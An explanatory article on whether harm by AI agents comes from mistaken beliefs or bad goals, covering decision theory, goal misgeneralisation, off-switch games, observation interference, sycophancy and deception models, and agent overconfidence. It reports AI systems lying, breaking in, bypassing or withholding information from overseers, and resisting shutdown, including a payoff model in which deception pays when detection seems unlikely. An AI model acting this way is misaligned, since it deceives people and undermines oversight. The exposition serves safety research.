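# Mistaken beliefs and bad goals as causes of harm by AI agents

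## What is the difference between a mistaken belief and a bad goal in an agent?

An AI agent is an AI model, now usually a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps by acting on its surroundings. The user normally states the goal in ordinary language. The model makes a plan, runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result and decides what to do next, with little human help. It needs tools to do this, such as a memory, a web browser or a command line, and code that connects the tools to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this code "scaffolding".

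*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act. When an agent is wrong about something, it may delete a file, send a payment or log in to a stranger's server, where a chatbot would produce a wrong sentence.

There are two broad explanations for why an agent does harm. It may have had a mistaken belief, for instance that a live database was a test copy. Or it may have understood the situation well enough and gone ahead, because its choices favour the wrong thing or give harm too little weight. The two can look the same from outside, and even the developer may change its mind about which explanation is right. Anthropic first attributed a set of 2026 break-ins by its Claude models mainly to a false belief, and later to biased reasoning and recklessness.

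### Beliefs, values and choices

The distinction comes from decision theory, the study of how agents choose. On the usual view, which has its critics, an agent's beliefs and desires together settle what it does, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. The best-known version is Leonard Savage's, from 1954, and it keeps beliefs and desires neatly apart. Savage starts with states, which are features of the world that the agent cannot control and may be unsure about, such as whether it will rain. Then there are outcomes, the good or bad things that happen to the agent or matter to it. An act ties each state to an outcome: going for a walk without an umbrella gives a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. Beliefs concern states and desires concern outcomes. A rational agent picks the act with the highest expected value:

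U(act) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

P is the probability that the agent gives to each state, u is the value it puts on each outcome, and the sum runs over all the states. P represents the agent's world-state beliefs, or what it takes to be true of its surroundings, while u represents its goal, including how much weight it gives to harm done in pursuing that goal. An error in either P or u can lead to the same bad act.

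Some AI systems have separate parts that roughly correspond to beliefs and goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes PlaNet, a 2018 agent with separate learned models for estimating the current state from observations, predicting how an action will change that state, and predicting the reward of a state. The first two are roughly its beliefs, and the reward model is roughly its goal. A language model has no such labelled parts, and in 2022 it was an open question how far networks of that kind plan towards goals they represent internally. So "belief" and "goal", when applied to a language model, are best read as names for patterns in what it does across many situations, without implying anything about consciousness.

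### One deletion, three agents

Suppose that an agent is clearing up a company's cloud storage and comes to a volume that it could delete. The volume may be a leftover test copy. It may also be production, the live data on which the company's customers depend. Finishing the task is worth 1. Deleting production data costs H = 1,000. Leaving the volume alone is worth 0. If p is the probability that the volume is production, the expected value of deleting it is

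(1 − p) × 1 + p × (1 − H) = 1 − pH

The agent should therefore delete the volume only if pH is below 1, which requires p to be below 0.1%. An agent that is 99% sure it has found a test copy should still leave the volume alone, because deleting it has an expected value of −9.

Now let three agents meet this volume, which is in fact production, and let all three delete it.

Agent A puts the probability of production at 0.01%. It gives the harm its full weight of 1,000, gets an expected value of 0.9 and deletes. The choice is right given what the agent believes, but that belief is badly wrong.

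Agent B knows that the volume is production. It deletes because the loss of the data counts for nothing in its choices.

Agent C thinks there is a 5% chance that the volume is production, and deletes it anyway. If C chooses by expected value, and H is the harm it assigns to deleting a production volume, then 0.05 × H must be less than 1, the benefit of deleting. C therefore values the harm at less than 20, which is under a fiftieth of the true harm.

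| Agent | Its probability of production | Its weight on the harm | Value of deleting, on its own weights | Value of deleting, on its beliefs but with H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 100% | 0 | 1 | −999 |
| C | 5% | under 20 | above 0 | −49 |

We can distinguish A from B by asking whether each agent would have acted if it had known the facts. A would have stopped if it had known that the volume was in production, so the loss was a mistaken-belief harm, which is harm that an agent would not have done had it known the relevant facts. B already knew them, so its deletion was a goal-caused harm, which is harm that an agent would still do if it knew.

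"Relevant facts" has to mean the facts that make the act harmful. If someone tells B that the company shuts down any agent that touches production, B may well stop too, but it will have stopped to protect itself, while still giving no weight to the data.

C is reckless, meaning that it goes ahead despite a recognised chance of serious harm that the task does not justify (lawyers use the word in much the same sense). C also shows a limit of the counterfactual test. If C gives the harm a weight of 15, then once it is told that the volume is production, deleting is worth 1 − 15 = −14, so C stops, just as A did. The counterfactual test alone therefore classifies C's deletion as a mistaken-belief harm. But C need not have been mistaken about anything, because if one in twenty volumes of this sort is production, its 5% estimate was accurate.

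The opposite change, which leaves the agent's beliefs as they were but corrects the weight it gives to harm, distinguishes C from A. With that change, A would still have acted, but B and C would not. "It would have stopped if it had known" is a much weaker defence than it sounds, because it is equally true of an agent that saw the danger and risked other people's data anyway.

An agent could also have both A's false belief and B's indifference. It would delete the volume believing it was a test copy, and its record would look just like A's. The test correctly classes this harm as goal-caused, since better information would not have prevented the deletion, but nobody would learn that from this incident alone.

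This difficulty is general, because a single choice shows only that the product pH was below 1 on the agent's own estimate of p and the value it gave H. An agent that puts p at 5% and the harm at 19 will delete, and so will one that puts p at 0.05% and the harm at the full 1,000. Savage proved that an agent's preferences can fix its probabilities uniquely, but the proof needs a consistent ranking of an enormous range of acts, including some that nobody could perform, and an incident supplies only one act. Some philosophers doubt that even the full ranking would be enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, they object that the probabilities and values worked out from an agent's preferences need not be its actual beliefs and desires.

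*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, draws a similar distinction. It calls harm "misalignment" when an AI system knowingly causes it against the developer's intent, and a "mistake" when the system did not know that harm would follow. Its example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. The paper defines "knowingly" broadly, to cover any harm whose cause someone could in principle find inside the system or its training, even if the system could not put that cause into words. A mistake is caused by outside circumstances that nobody told the system about, as when it jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral. Neither this boundary nor the counterfactual test is wrong, but they classify some incidents differently. Harm from a false belief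 instilled by training would count as misalignment under the paper's definition, but as a mistaken-belief harm under the counterfactual test.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues set mistakes aside for most of their paper. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, works well when there is no adversary. By severe harm they mean harm to humanity as a whole, so their argument provides little evidence about how much everyday damage, such as a lost database, mistaken agents cause.

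### What a false world-state belief is not

Writing about AI policy often calls both mistaken beliefs and bad goals "misalignment". In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a piece for the think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno calls a system misaligned whenever its behaviour diverges from what developers or users intended. This definition covers both a model that advises someone to walk to a car wash to avoid the traffic and one that lies to further some deeper aim. Musheno recognises the problem and arranges the cases on a spectrum, from ordinary errors through strategic misbehaviour to lasting hostile objectives. But ordering cases by seriousness does not sort them by cause, and different causes can do equal harm, as when Agent A's ordinary error destroyed exactly as much data as Agent B's indifference.

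A false belief about the world is easy to confuse with a mistake about what people want. Imagine an agent that knows the volume holds production data, but thinks the company is retiring the product and wants the data gone. Rereading the volume's label would not correct this mistake, but asking the owner would. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, distinguishes an assistant that fails to foresee a side effect, because it does not know enough about the world, from one that foresees the side effect but does not realize that the person it works for would mind. Christiano defines alignment by motive, so he counts both assistants as aligned because both are trying to do what the person wants. The same is true of an assistant that buys apples for someone without realizing they prefer oranges. Christiano concedes that the definition is "extremely imprecise", that it is unclear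 how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system, and that a broader definition would be defensible. The narrow definition is more useful for tracing the cause of an incident, because an agent that misreads its instructions and an agent that disregards them need different fixes.

Lack of skill differs from both. Suppose the agent knows the volume holds production data, wants to keep the data safe, and writes a script to copy it elsewhere before deleting the original. The script silently cuts off long files. The agent was right about which system it was on and what was at stake, but it wrote a faulty script. The line between lack of skill and mistaken belief is blurred here, because the agent presumably believed, falsely, that the script would work. Still, the error came from poor workmanship rather than a misreading of its surroundings, so a clearer label on the volume would not have prevented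 it.

Finally, an agent can state something false without believing it. After the deletion, A and B might both write "I thought this was a test copy," which would be an honest account of an error from A but a lie from B. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test to distinguish such cases, with 1,500 examples that each concern a proposition with a known answer. The researchers put the model under pressure to misstate the answer, for example by having it write material for an organisation that would prefer a different one. Separately, they asked about the same proposition several times in a neutral way, and took a consistent reply as the model's belief. They classed a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief, and the belief itself as inaccurate if it contradicted the known answer.

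Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but if anything less honest (−0.60). Among the leading models that Ren and colleagues tested, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are only of historical interest. The method is also limited to statements of plain fact, and doesn't cover an agent's view of which machine it is connected to. Its automatic scoring is imperfect, agreeing with the researchers' own labels on 86% of the 150 examples they checked by hand. The results still show that a model can be knowledgeable without being honest, so an agent's account of what it believed is evidence but not proof.

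### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can learn a bad goal even when its developer specifies the reward correctly. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for what it does. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations that such a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

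Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new environment, the agent still acts capably but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. They contrast this with capability failure, where the agent gets stuck or dies. They call the reward the "intended objective" and what the agent seems to pursue its "behavioural objective". In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward throughout training, so the agent could have learned either, and going right was apparently easier. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

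This may not be a fault in the goal. An agent that wanted the coin but could recognise it only at the end of a level would also run right, and Langosco and colleagues mention failure to recognise the coin as a possibility. Their definition is based on behaviour, so it doesn't settle the question. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where ignorance is a less likely explanation. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that instead, and kept following it as its reward fell further and further below zero, even though it could observe the reward. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of capability and lost much less reward.

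Language models do this too. Shah, Varma and colleagues showed Gopher, a DeepMind model, ten worked sums, each with two unknowns and a dialogue in which the computer asks for their values. Given "6 + 2", Gopher asked "What's 6?", presumably not because it lacked the information. It seems to have learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering. Their definition does not require the model to represent that goal internally or desire to pursue it.

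Ngo and colleagues explain why the distinction matters. If an agent plans with a model of how the world works and a separate model of reward, improving its world model will probably make it less clumsy. But if its reward model is wrong, the same improvement may make things worse, because the agent now pursues the wrong goal more competently. In the deletion example, better information would have stopped A but would only make B more efficient.

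Changing the training objective can apparently make an agent less likely to learn a bad goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the best average result with training to minimise the worst expected regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable result. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive approximate training for the best average result, but not approximate training to minimise the worst expected regret. In experiments in small grid worlds, regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better, though they did not always find the policies that the theory calls for.

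Nate Soares, in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, objects that the term "misgeneralisation" lumps together two ways in which an AI that seemed to make people happy in training could later harm them. In the first, the AI does care about something like happiness, but its concept goes wrong at the extremes, and it ends up locking people in cells and filling them with opiates. In the second, it never pursued happiness. It had a mixture of other drives that happened to produce helpful behaviour in training but stopped doing so once circumstances changed. Soares thinks the term is misleading in both cases, and more so in the second. Humans who use condoms, for example, are not misapplying a concept of reproductive fitness, because they were never trying to pursue it. He worries that people will treat the whole problem as a lack of skill that a smarter AI will outgrow. He grants that a capable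 AI will very likely understand what people mean by happiness, but getting it to care is a separate problem.

In the comments on that post, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied that "generalisation" need not refer to anything in the agent's mind. An agent is trained in some situations and then acts in others, and how it generalised is simply how it acts in the new ones. The "mis" expresses the programmer's judgment, much as a programmer says that software "did the wrong thing" without supposing that it tried to do the right one. Another commenter thought the term still implied a natural, correct way to generalise, and suggested "malgeneralisation", but worried that people would hear "malicious" in it. A further reply, apparently from one of Langosco's coauthors, favoured keeping the term for the mixture of drives and calling the opiate case misspecification, because an AI that is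 rewarded for happiness and produces it in a horrible way still earns a high reward.

Byrnes's reading is consistent, and the field has largely kept the word; Shah, Irpan and colleagues still used it in 2025. But Soares is right that it risks causing confusion, especially when the question is whether an agent was mistaken. "Misgeneralised" suggests that the agent got a fact wrong and would act differently if corrected. If the CoinRun agent really had learned to go right, telling it where the coin was would not have changed its behaviour.

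## Can an agent with the right goal do harm because it sees only part of the world?

Yes, it can. An agent clearing up cloud storage cannot look at a volume and see that customers depend on it. It has to infer whether they do from a label, a file listing or an error message. This is called partial observability, which means that the agent receives signals about the state of the world but never sees the state itself. Partial observability alone causes some harm, even when the agent weighs harm correctly and draws the right conclusions from what it sees.

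### Belief states and repeated checks

The standard model of an agent that sees only part of the world is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought methods for solving POMDPs from operations research into AI. A POMDP has a set of possible world states, a set of actions and a set of observations. The probabilities T give the chance that an action turns one state into another, and the probabilities O give the chance of each observation in each state. A reward function scores the results.

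Since the agent can't see the state, it keeps a belief state b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it updates b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum over all the old states s gives the predicted probability of each new state after the action. The factor O then raises the probability of states in which the observation was likely and lowers the rest, and the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A language model doesn't keep a table of these probabilities. It has the text of its past commands and their outputs, and only experiments can show how accurately it infers the state of the world from that text.

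Return to the volume that an agent could delete, where finishing the task is worth 1 and destroying production data costs 1,000. Suppose that 10% of such volumes are production and the rest are staging, meaning copies for testing. The agent can read a label. On a staging volume the label reads "staging" 95% of the time. On a production volume it reads "staging" 20% of the time, because people make mistakes. Reading the label does nothing to the volume, so only O matters. After one reading of "staging", the probability of production is

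p = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

The expected value of deleting is 1 − 1,000p, which is still negative, so the agent should leave the volume alone. Each further independent check that returns "staging" multiplies the odds that the volume is production by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21.

| Readings of "staging" | Probability of production | Value of deleting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −99 |
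| 1 | 2.3% | −21.9 |
| 2 | 0.49% | −3.9 |
| 3 | 0.104% | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.022% | 0.78 |

Three readings leave the probability of production just above the 0.1% threshold, and a fourth brings it below. An agent that takes four readings, and deletes only if they all show "staging", gains 0.57 per volume on average, so the checks are worth making if the penalty for each is less than about 0.14. It will also destroy production data about once in every 6,250 volumes. That is a mistaken-belief harm, even though the agent made no error, since the 0.022% probability it gave production was exactly right.

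This calculation holds only if the readings are independent. If all four come from one configuration file, the last three add nothing and p stays at 2.3%. An agent that counts them as separate evidence will estimate p about a hundred times too low and go ahead with the deletion. It will destroy production data on one volume in 50 and lose about 19 per volume on average.

Even slight dependence between errors can defeat repeated checking. Suppose that 5% of production volumes have a fault that makes every reading come out as "staging", while other misreadings are independent and keep the overall error rate at 20%. Four readings of "staging" then lower p to 0.69%, its minimum. A fifth raises it slightly, because a real staging label is misread one time in twenty, while a faulty production label always reads "staging", so a long unanimous run starts to count as evidence of the fault. Even if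 the fault affected only 1% of production volumes, no number of readings would bring p below 0.1%. The agent would need a different kind of evidence, such as a record of customer traffic or an answer from the owner.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent should ask before it acts. A robot wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the human, who knows U. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

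A rational human will allow the action if U is positive and press the switch if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the expected value of max(U, 0). This is never less than the robot would get by acting or by switching itself off, and it is strictly more whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In the volume example, after four readings of "staging", the agent is 99.98% sure what the owner would say. Even so, asking an owner who knows what the volume is would be worth 0.9998, while deleting it at once is worth 0.78 and leaving it is worth 0.

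Waiting for a human's decision works only if the human decides well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch. A robot that is certain about what the human wants has reason to wait only if the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

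The game is about a robot's uncertainty over human preferences, but a footnote in the 2016 paper extends the argument to facts. Even a robot that knew the human's preferences exactly might lack "some key datum" that the human has, and so choose an action the human knows to be disastrous. An off switch therefore protects against false beliefs about the world as well as bad goals.

### When the human cannot see everything either

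In the original game, the human knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The human and the agent each receive their own observation, and the agent then chooses, as before, between acting, waiting and switching itself off. Both receive the same payoff, so their goals can't conflict, but the best joint strategy sometimes requires the agent to bypass the human.

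The paper's main example is the File Deletion Game. A human wants to delete some files on a computer whose operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the human knows which it is. The agent has code for the job that is equally likely to be written for version 1.0 (legacy code) or version 2.0 (modern code), and only the agent knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following.

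| Version (seen by the human) | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks. The human then learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the human agrees. Averaged over the four combinations, the pair earns (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

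Suppose instead that the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the pair now also collects the 3 from running legacy code on version 1.0, and earns an average of (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal strategy. Yet in a quarter of games, the agent runs legacy code on version 2.0 without permission, and the code fails. Neither player can detect the mismatch, because the human sees only the version and the agent sees only the code.

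The obvious remedy is for the agent to tell the human which code it has. The pair could then run only the two compatible combinations and earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2 on average. The paper proves that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring to the human is optimal. Limited communication is less reliable, because in some games an agent that always asks the human will almost never ask once it has one more message to choose from.

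More information has similarly mixed effects. It never lowers the pair's expected payoff in optimal play, whichever side receives it. The agent can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to if it knows everything the human knows. Between those extremes, deference does not rise steadily as the human learns more.

A variant of the game shows this. It has three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two equally likely types of code. Type A yields +1, −2 and +3 on the three versions, and type B yields −5, +3 and +3. If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent does best by always asking, and the average payoff is 1. If the human sees the whole number, the agent does best by running type A without asking and asking only about type B, which raises the average to 4/3. The better-informed human can veto the worst combination, type B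 on version 1.0, but only if being asked reliably indicates that the code is type B. The paper also has a game in which giving the agent less information makes it defer less.

Garber and colleagues argue that an agent that bypasses its human is a concern even when doing so maximises the payoff they share, because the payoff in such a model may leave out some of what people care about. They also acknowledge that the game lasts a single round, that asking doesn't reduce the payoff, and that they don't know how often such situations come up in practice. The examples do show that an agent's bypassing a human is not, by itself, evidence that its goals differ from the human's.

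One response is to make deference a goal in its own right. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate objectives, weighted so that waiting for the human outweighs everything else, including usefulness. The agent then waits regardless of what it or the human knows. In the File Deletion Game without messages, this rule would lower the pair's average payoff by 3/4 per game, though Nayebi also lets the agent send truthful messages, which could recover the loss. A human who sees too little may still approve something harmful, and Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the standard for deference yet do more harm than good on average.

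### Hiding evidence to be helpful

An agent that shares a human's goals may have reason to hide things from the human. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study games in which a human and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the human knows, and each sees only part of the world. They say that the assistant interferes with observations when it takes an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

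In the paper's example, a human asks a computer to list the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions will work with the other software on the machine, and the human doesn't. The assistant can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove every version that won't work, so that any version the human picks will work. The paper proves that in some games every optimal strategy requires interference of this kind. Interference is unnecessary if the assistant can communicate freely, or if it knows nothing that the human doesn't.

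Whether this counts as hiding information depends on what the human knows about the assistant. A human who knows that it removes only incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one, while others just see a list with items missing. The paper proves that interference is never necessary when it is judged by what the informed human learns.

Emmons and colleagues show that human error can also give a helpful assistant a reason to withhold information. Suppose that one of two settings for a command is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact value, while a short summary says only which setting is better. The paper assumes that people choose wrongly more often when the options are close in value. A reader of the summary compares 0 with the average, 4, but a reader of the manual compares 0 with 1 half the time.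 With the paper's parameters, the reader's choice is worth 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so a helpful assistant withholds the manual.

The assistant in the CUDA example is right about which versions work. If it were wrong, the shortened list would also hide the evidence that might have led the human to correct it. An investigator who later noticed the missing entries could easily think the assistant had hidden them on purpose, when it had been trying to help and had a false belief.

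### Beliefs that evidence cannot correct

The agents discussed so far understand how their evidence comes about. An agent that doesn't may stay wrong however much it sees. If it assigns a probability of exactly zero to being in production, Bayes' rule will keep that probability at zero whatever it observes. It may also explain the evidence away. If it thinks it is in an exercise whose designers would have copied the production labels faithfully, it will expect a "production" label just as much in the exercise as in real production, so reading one will not change its mind.

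A mistake about what people want can be just as hard to correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system that learns a human's preferences by estimating one unknown number in a reward formula. In 10% of cases, a programming error has reversed a sign in the formula. The faulty system then favours an action that may leave the human worse off by 50, whatever the unknown number turns out to be, so an order to shut down gives it no reason to stop. More evidence doesn't help, because the correct formula is not among the possibilities the system considers. Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown order solves the problem in the simplest version of the example, but not if the system can avoid the situations in which the order would work.

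Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, build a general theory on this idea. They argue that sycophancy, hallucination and deception in language models can be rational responses to a flawed model of the world. They call an agent's model misspecified if no version of it that the agent can represent matches reality. The agent adopts whichever version best fits the data that its own actions produce, then does what looks best under that version. An action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept they take from the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo, if the data it produces make it look best again.

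In the sycophancy model, an assistant can either agree with a user's false belief or correct it. Agreement earns approval with probability p_S and correction with probability p_H. The assistant wrongly assumes that the two must add up to 1, so that if agreeing is rewarded with probability θ, correcting is rewarded with probability 1 − θ. If it agrees a fraction π of the time, the best-fitting value is

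θ* = π p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H)

The assistant prefers to agree whenever θ* is above 0.5. Suppose that agreement is rewarded with probability p_S = 0.6 and honesty with probability p_H = 0.8. An assistant that always agrees finds θ* = 0.6, concludes that honesty would be rewarded only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. One that always corrects the user finds θ* = 0.2 and stays honest. Both habits are therefore stable. If both probabilities are below 0.5, neither habit is stable, because each makes the other look better and the assistant switches back and forth. Honesty is the only stable habit when p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it.

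Xu and colleagues contrast this with an assistant whose model is correct, which picks whichever action is rewarded more. But that assistant already knows both probabilities. An assistant that had to learn them, and had only ever agreed, would have no data on honesty. It could keep agreeing because it assumed, without evidence, that honesty would be rewarded less, even if its model were correctly specified. The switching back and forth depends on the flawed model, but an assistant may get stuck on agreement just because it never tries honesty.

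The deception model gives an agent 100 points for a deception that succeeds, −100 for one that fails and 10 for honesty. Deception therefore scores higher on average than honesty if the chance of being caught is below 45%. The agent's estimate of that chance can only fall within a fixed range. If the range is 0 to 10% and the true chance is 90%, the agent will settle on 10% and never correct it. It will expect to gain 80 points from each deception but lose 80 on average. If the whole range lies above 45%, the agent will always be honest. The paper concludes that developers should shape what an agent is able to believe, which it calls "Subjective Model Engineering".

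This is a weak case for blaming beliefs. The deceptive agent is mistaken about its own chance of being caught. Telling it the truth would deter it, but would not make it care about the people it deceives. The harm comes from its goal, as it does with an agent that spares production data only to avoid being shut down. The sycophantic assistant also has a questionable goal, since it wants approval. If agreement really were rewarded more often than honesty, a perfectly informed assistant with that goal would agree. An agent that stays honest because it always expects to be caught is relying on a belief that may be false, and would have reason to deceive if it discovered the mistake.

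The theory also assumes that the environment never changes, that the agent's beliefs eventually settle on the best-fitting model, that the agent acts optimally on those beliefs, and that it can never adopt a richer model. The last assumption is hard to accept for language models, which can easily describe a user who rewards both agreement and honesty. A particular language model might still behave as though agreement and honesty were opposites, so Xu and colleagues tested six, including Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano.

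To test the sycophancy theory, researchers told each model to maximise a user satisfaction score and gave it users with false beliefs, such as that the earth is flat. At each of 50 steps, the model chose whether to agree with the user or correct them, with its last ten choices and scores in the prompt. The results broadly matched the theory. Models were reliably honest when only honesty scored well, varied widely from run to run when both options did, and switched most often when neither did. But a much simpler habit, repeating whatever was just rewarded and switching after a failure, would produce much the same pattern without any model of the world. The experiment also left the models' weights unchanged, so it shows how they respond to a short history of scores, whereas the theory is supposed to explain habits that models acquire over long training.

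The deception experiment is even less informative, because the researchers wrote the fixed beliefs into the prompts. They told the overconfident agent that its risk of being caught was under 10%, and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". It kept choosing the deceptive option nearly every time, even when it was certain to be caught. This shows that models will act on a belief they have been told to hold, but not that training gives them such beliefs. The prompts also cast the overconfident agent as a hacker and told the pessimistic one that "Safety is your highest priority", so the difference in behaviour could have come from the goals they set as easily as from the beliefs.

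## How accurately do AI agents judge the state of the world, and do they know when they are unsure?

Recent experiments suggest that agents are usually too confident about how their work is going, and that the doubts they express often have little to do with whether anything is wrong. This is a problem even for an agent that weighs harm correctly, as Agent A did in the deletion example.

### Measuring calibration

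Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement is true. An agent that says it is 80% sure on a hundred occasions is well calibrated at that level if it is right on about eighty of them. There are two common measures. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability c and the outcome y, which is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false:

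Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always says 50% scores 0.25. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the N predictions into groups of similar confidence. It takes the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that came true, then averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size n:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |average confidence − share true|

Neither measure directly shows whether an agent can tell its successes from its failures. Researchers often measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

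The table compares four hypothetical ways of predicting the results of 100 tasks, of which the agent completes 30. In the last two rows, the agent splits the tasks into two halves, and all 30 successes fall in the first.

| Stated chance of success | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 80% on every task | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the first half, 50% on the second | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
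| 60% on the first half, 0% on the second | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

In the third row, the agent succeeds on 60% of the first half of its tasks and none of the second half, so the ECE is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |0.5 − 0| = 0.40. The agent is badly overconfident, but its estimates are useful because anyone with a record of its past results could read its "90%" as 60% and its "50%" as 0%, which gives the fourth row. Applying the same correction to the second row gives the first row, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in deciding which tasks to check.

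All these scores are averages, so they can hide rare but harmful errors. Suppose an agent gives every volume a 0.01% chance of holding production data, when 2% of them do. Its ECE and Brier score would both be about 0.02, which looks excellent, but it would delete every volume, including those with production data.

### From single questions to long runs

Language models have some self-knowledge when they answer quiz questions, which have fixed answers that the model's actions can't change. Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) set out to extend this result to agents.

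An agent's actions change the state it has to judge. Whether a database is still intact, for example, depends on which commands the agent ran earlier and whether they worked. Because the agent builds each belief on earlier ones, an error at one step carries over into the next, unlike a wrong answer on a quiz. An agent might issue a command to switch from production to staging, miss the warning that the switch failed, and send every later command to production.

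Small errors in an agent's confidence about each step also compound over a long run. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right but believes it gets 99.5% right, a difference that few quizzes would detect. If the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the run, it will expect to complete 61% of 100-step runs but will actually complete 37%. At 200 steps, it will expect 37% and get 13%. Real agents can catch and repair their mistakes, so their completion rates may be higher than this. But an unnoticed mistake can also lead the agent to misread what comes next, and then the errors are no longer independent.

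It isn't obvious what an agent's confidence at a single step should refer to. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that a long task usually has many valid routes, so there may be no clear answer to whether one step was correct. It therefore asks the agent at each step t for the probability that the whole run will succeed, given the history so far:

c_t ≈ P(Y = 1 | h_t)

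Here Y is 1 if the agent solves the task, and h_t contains the prompt, the earlier actions and their results. A single score over all tasks and steps can still overstate how well an agent judges its own progress. An agent that is confident on easy tasks and doubtful on hard ones will score well even if it never notices that a particular run has gone wrong. Confidence in success also mixes beliefs about the state of the world with beliefs about skill, since an agent may expect to fail because the system looks wrong or because the code looks difficult.

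### Agents predicting their own success

Kaddour and colleagues gave GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of demanding software problems. In each case, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success at several points. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the code. During the run, it saw the steps taken so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. The table shows the average estimates.

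| Model | Actual success | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | Reviewing the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
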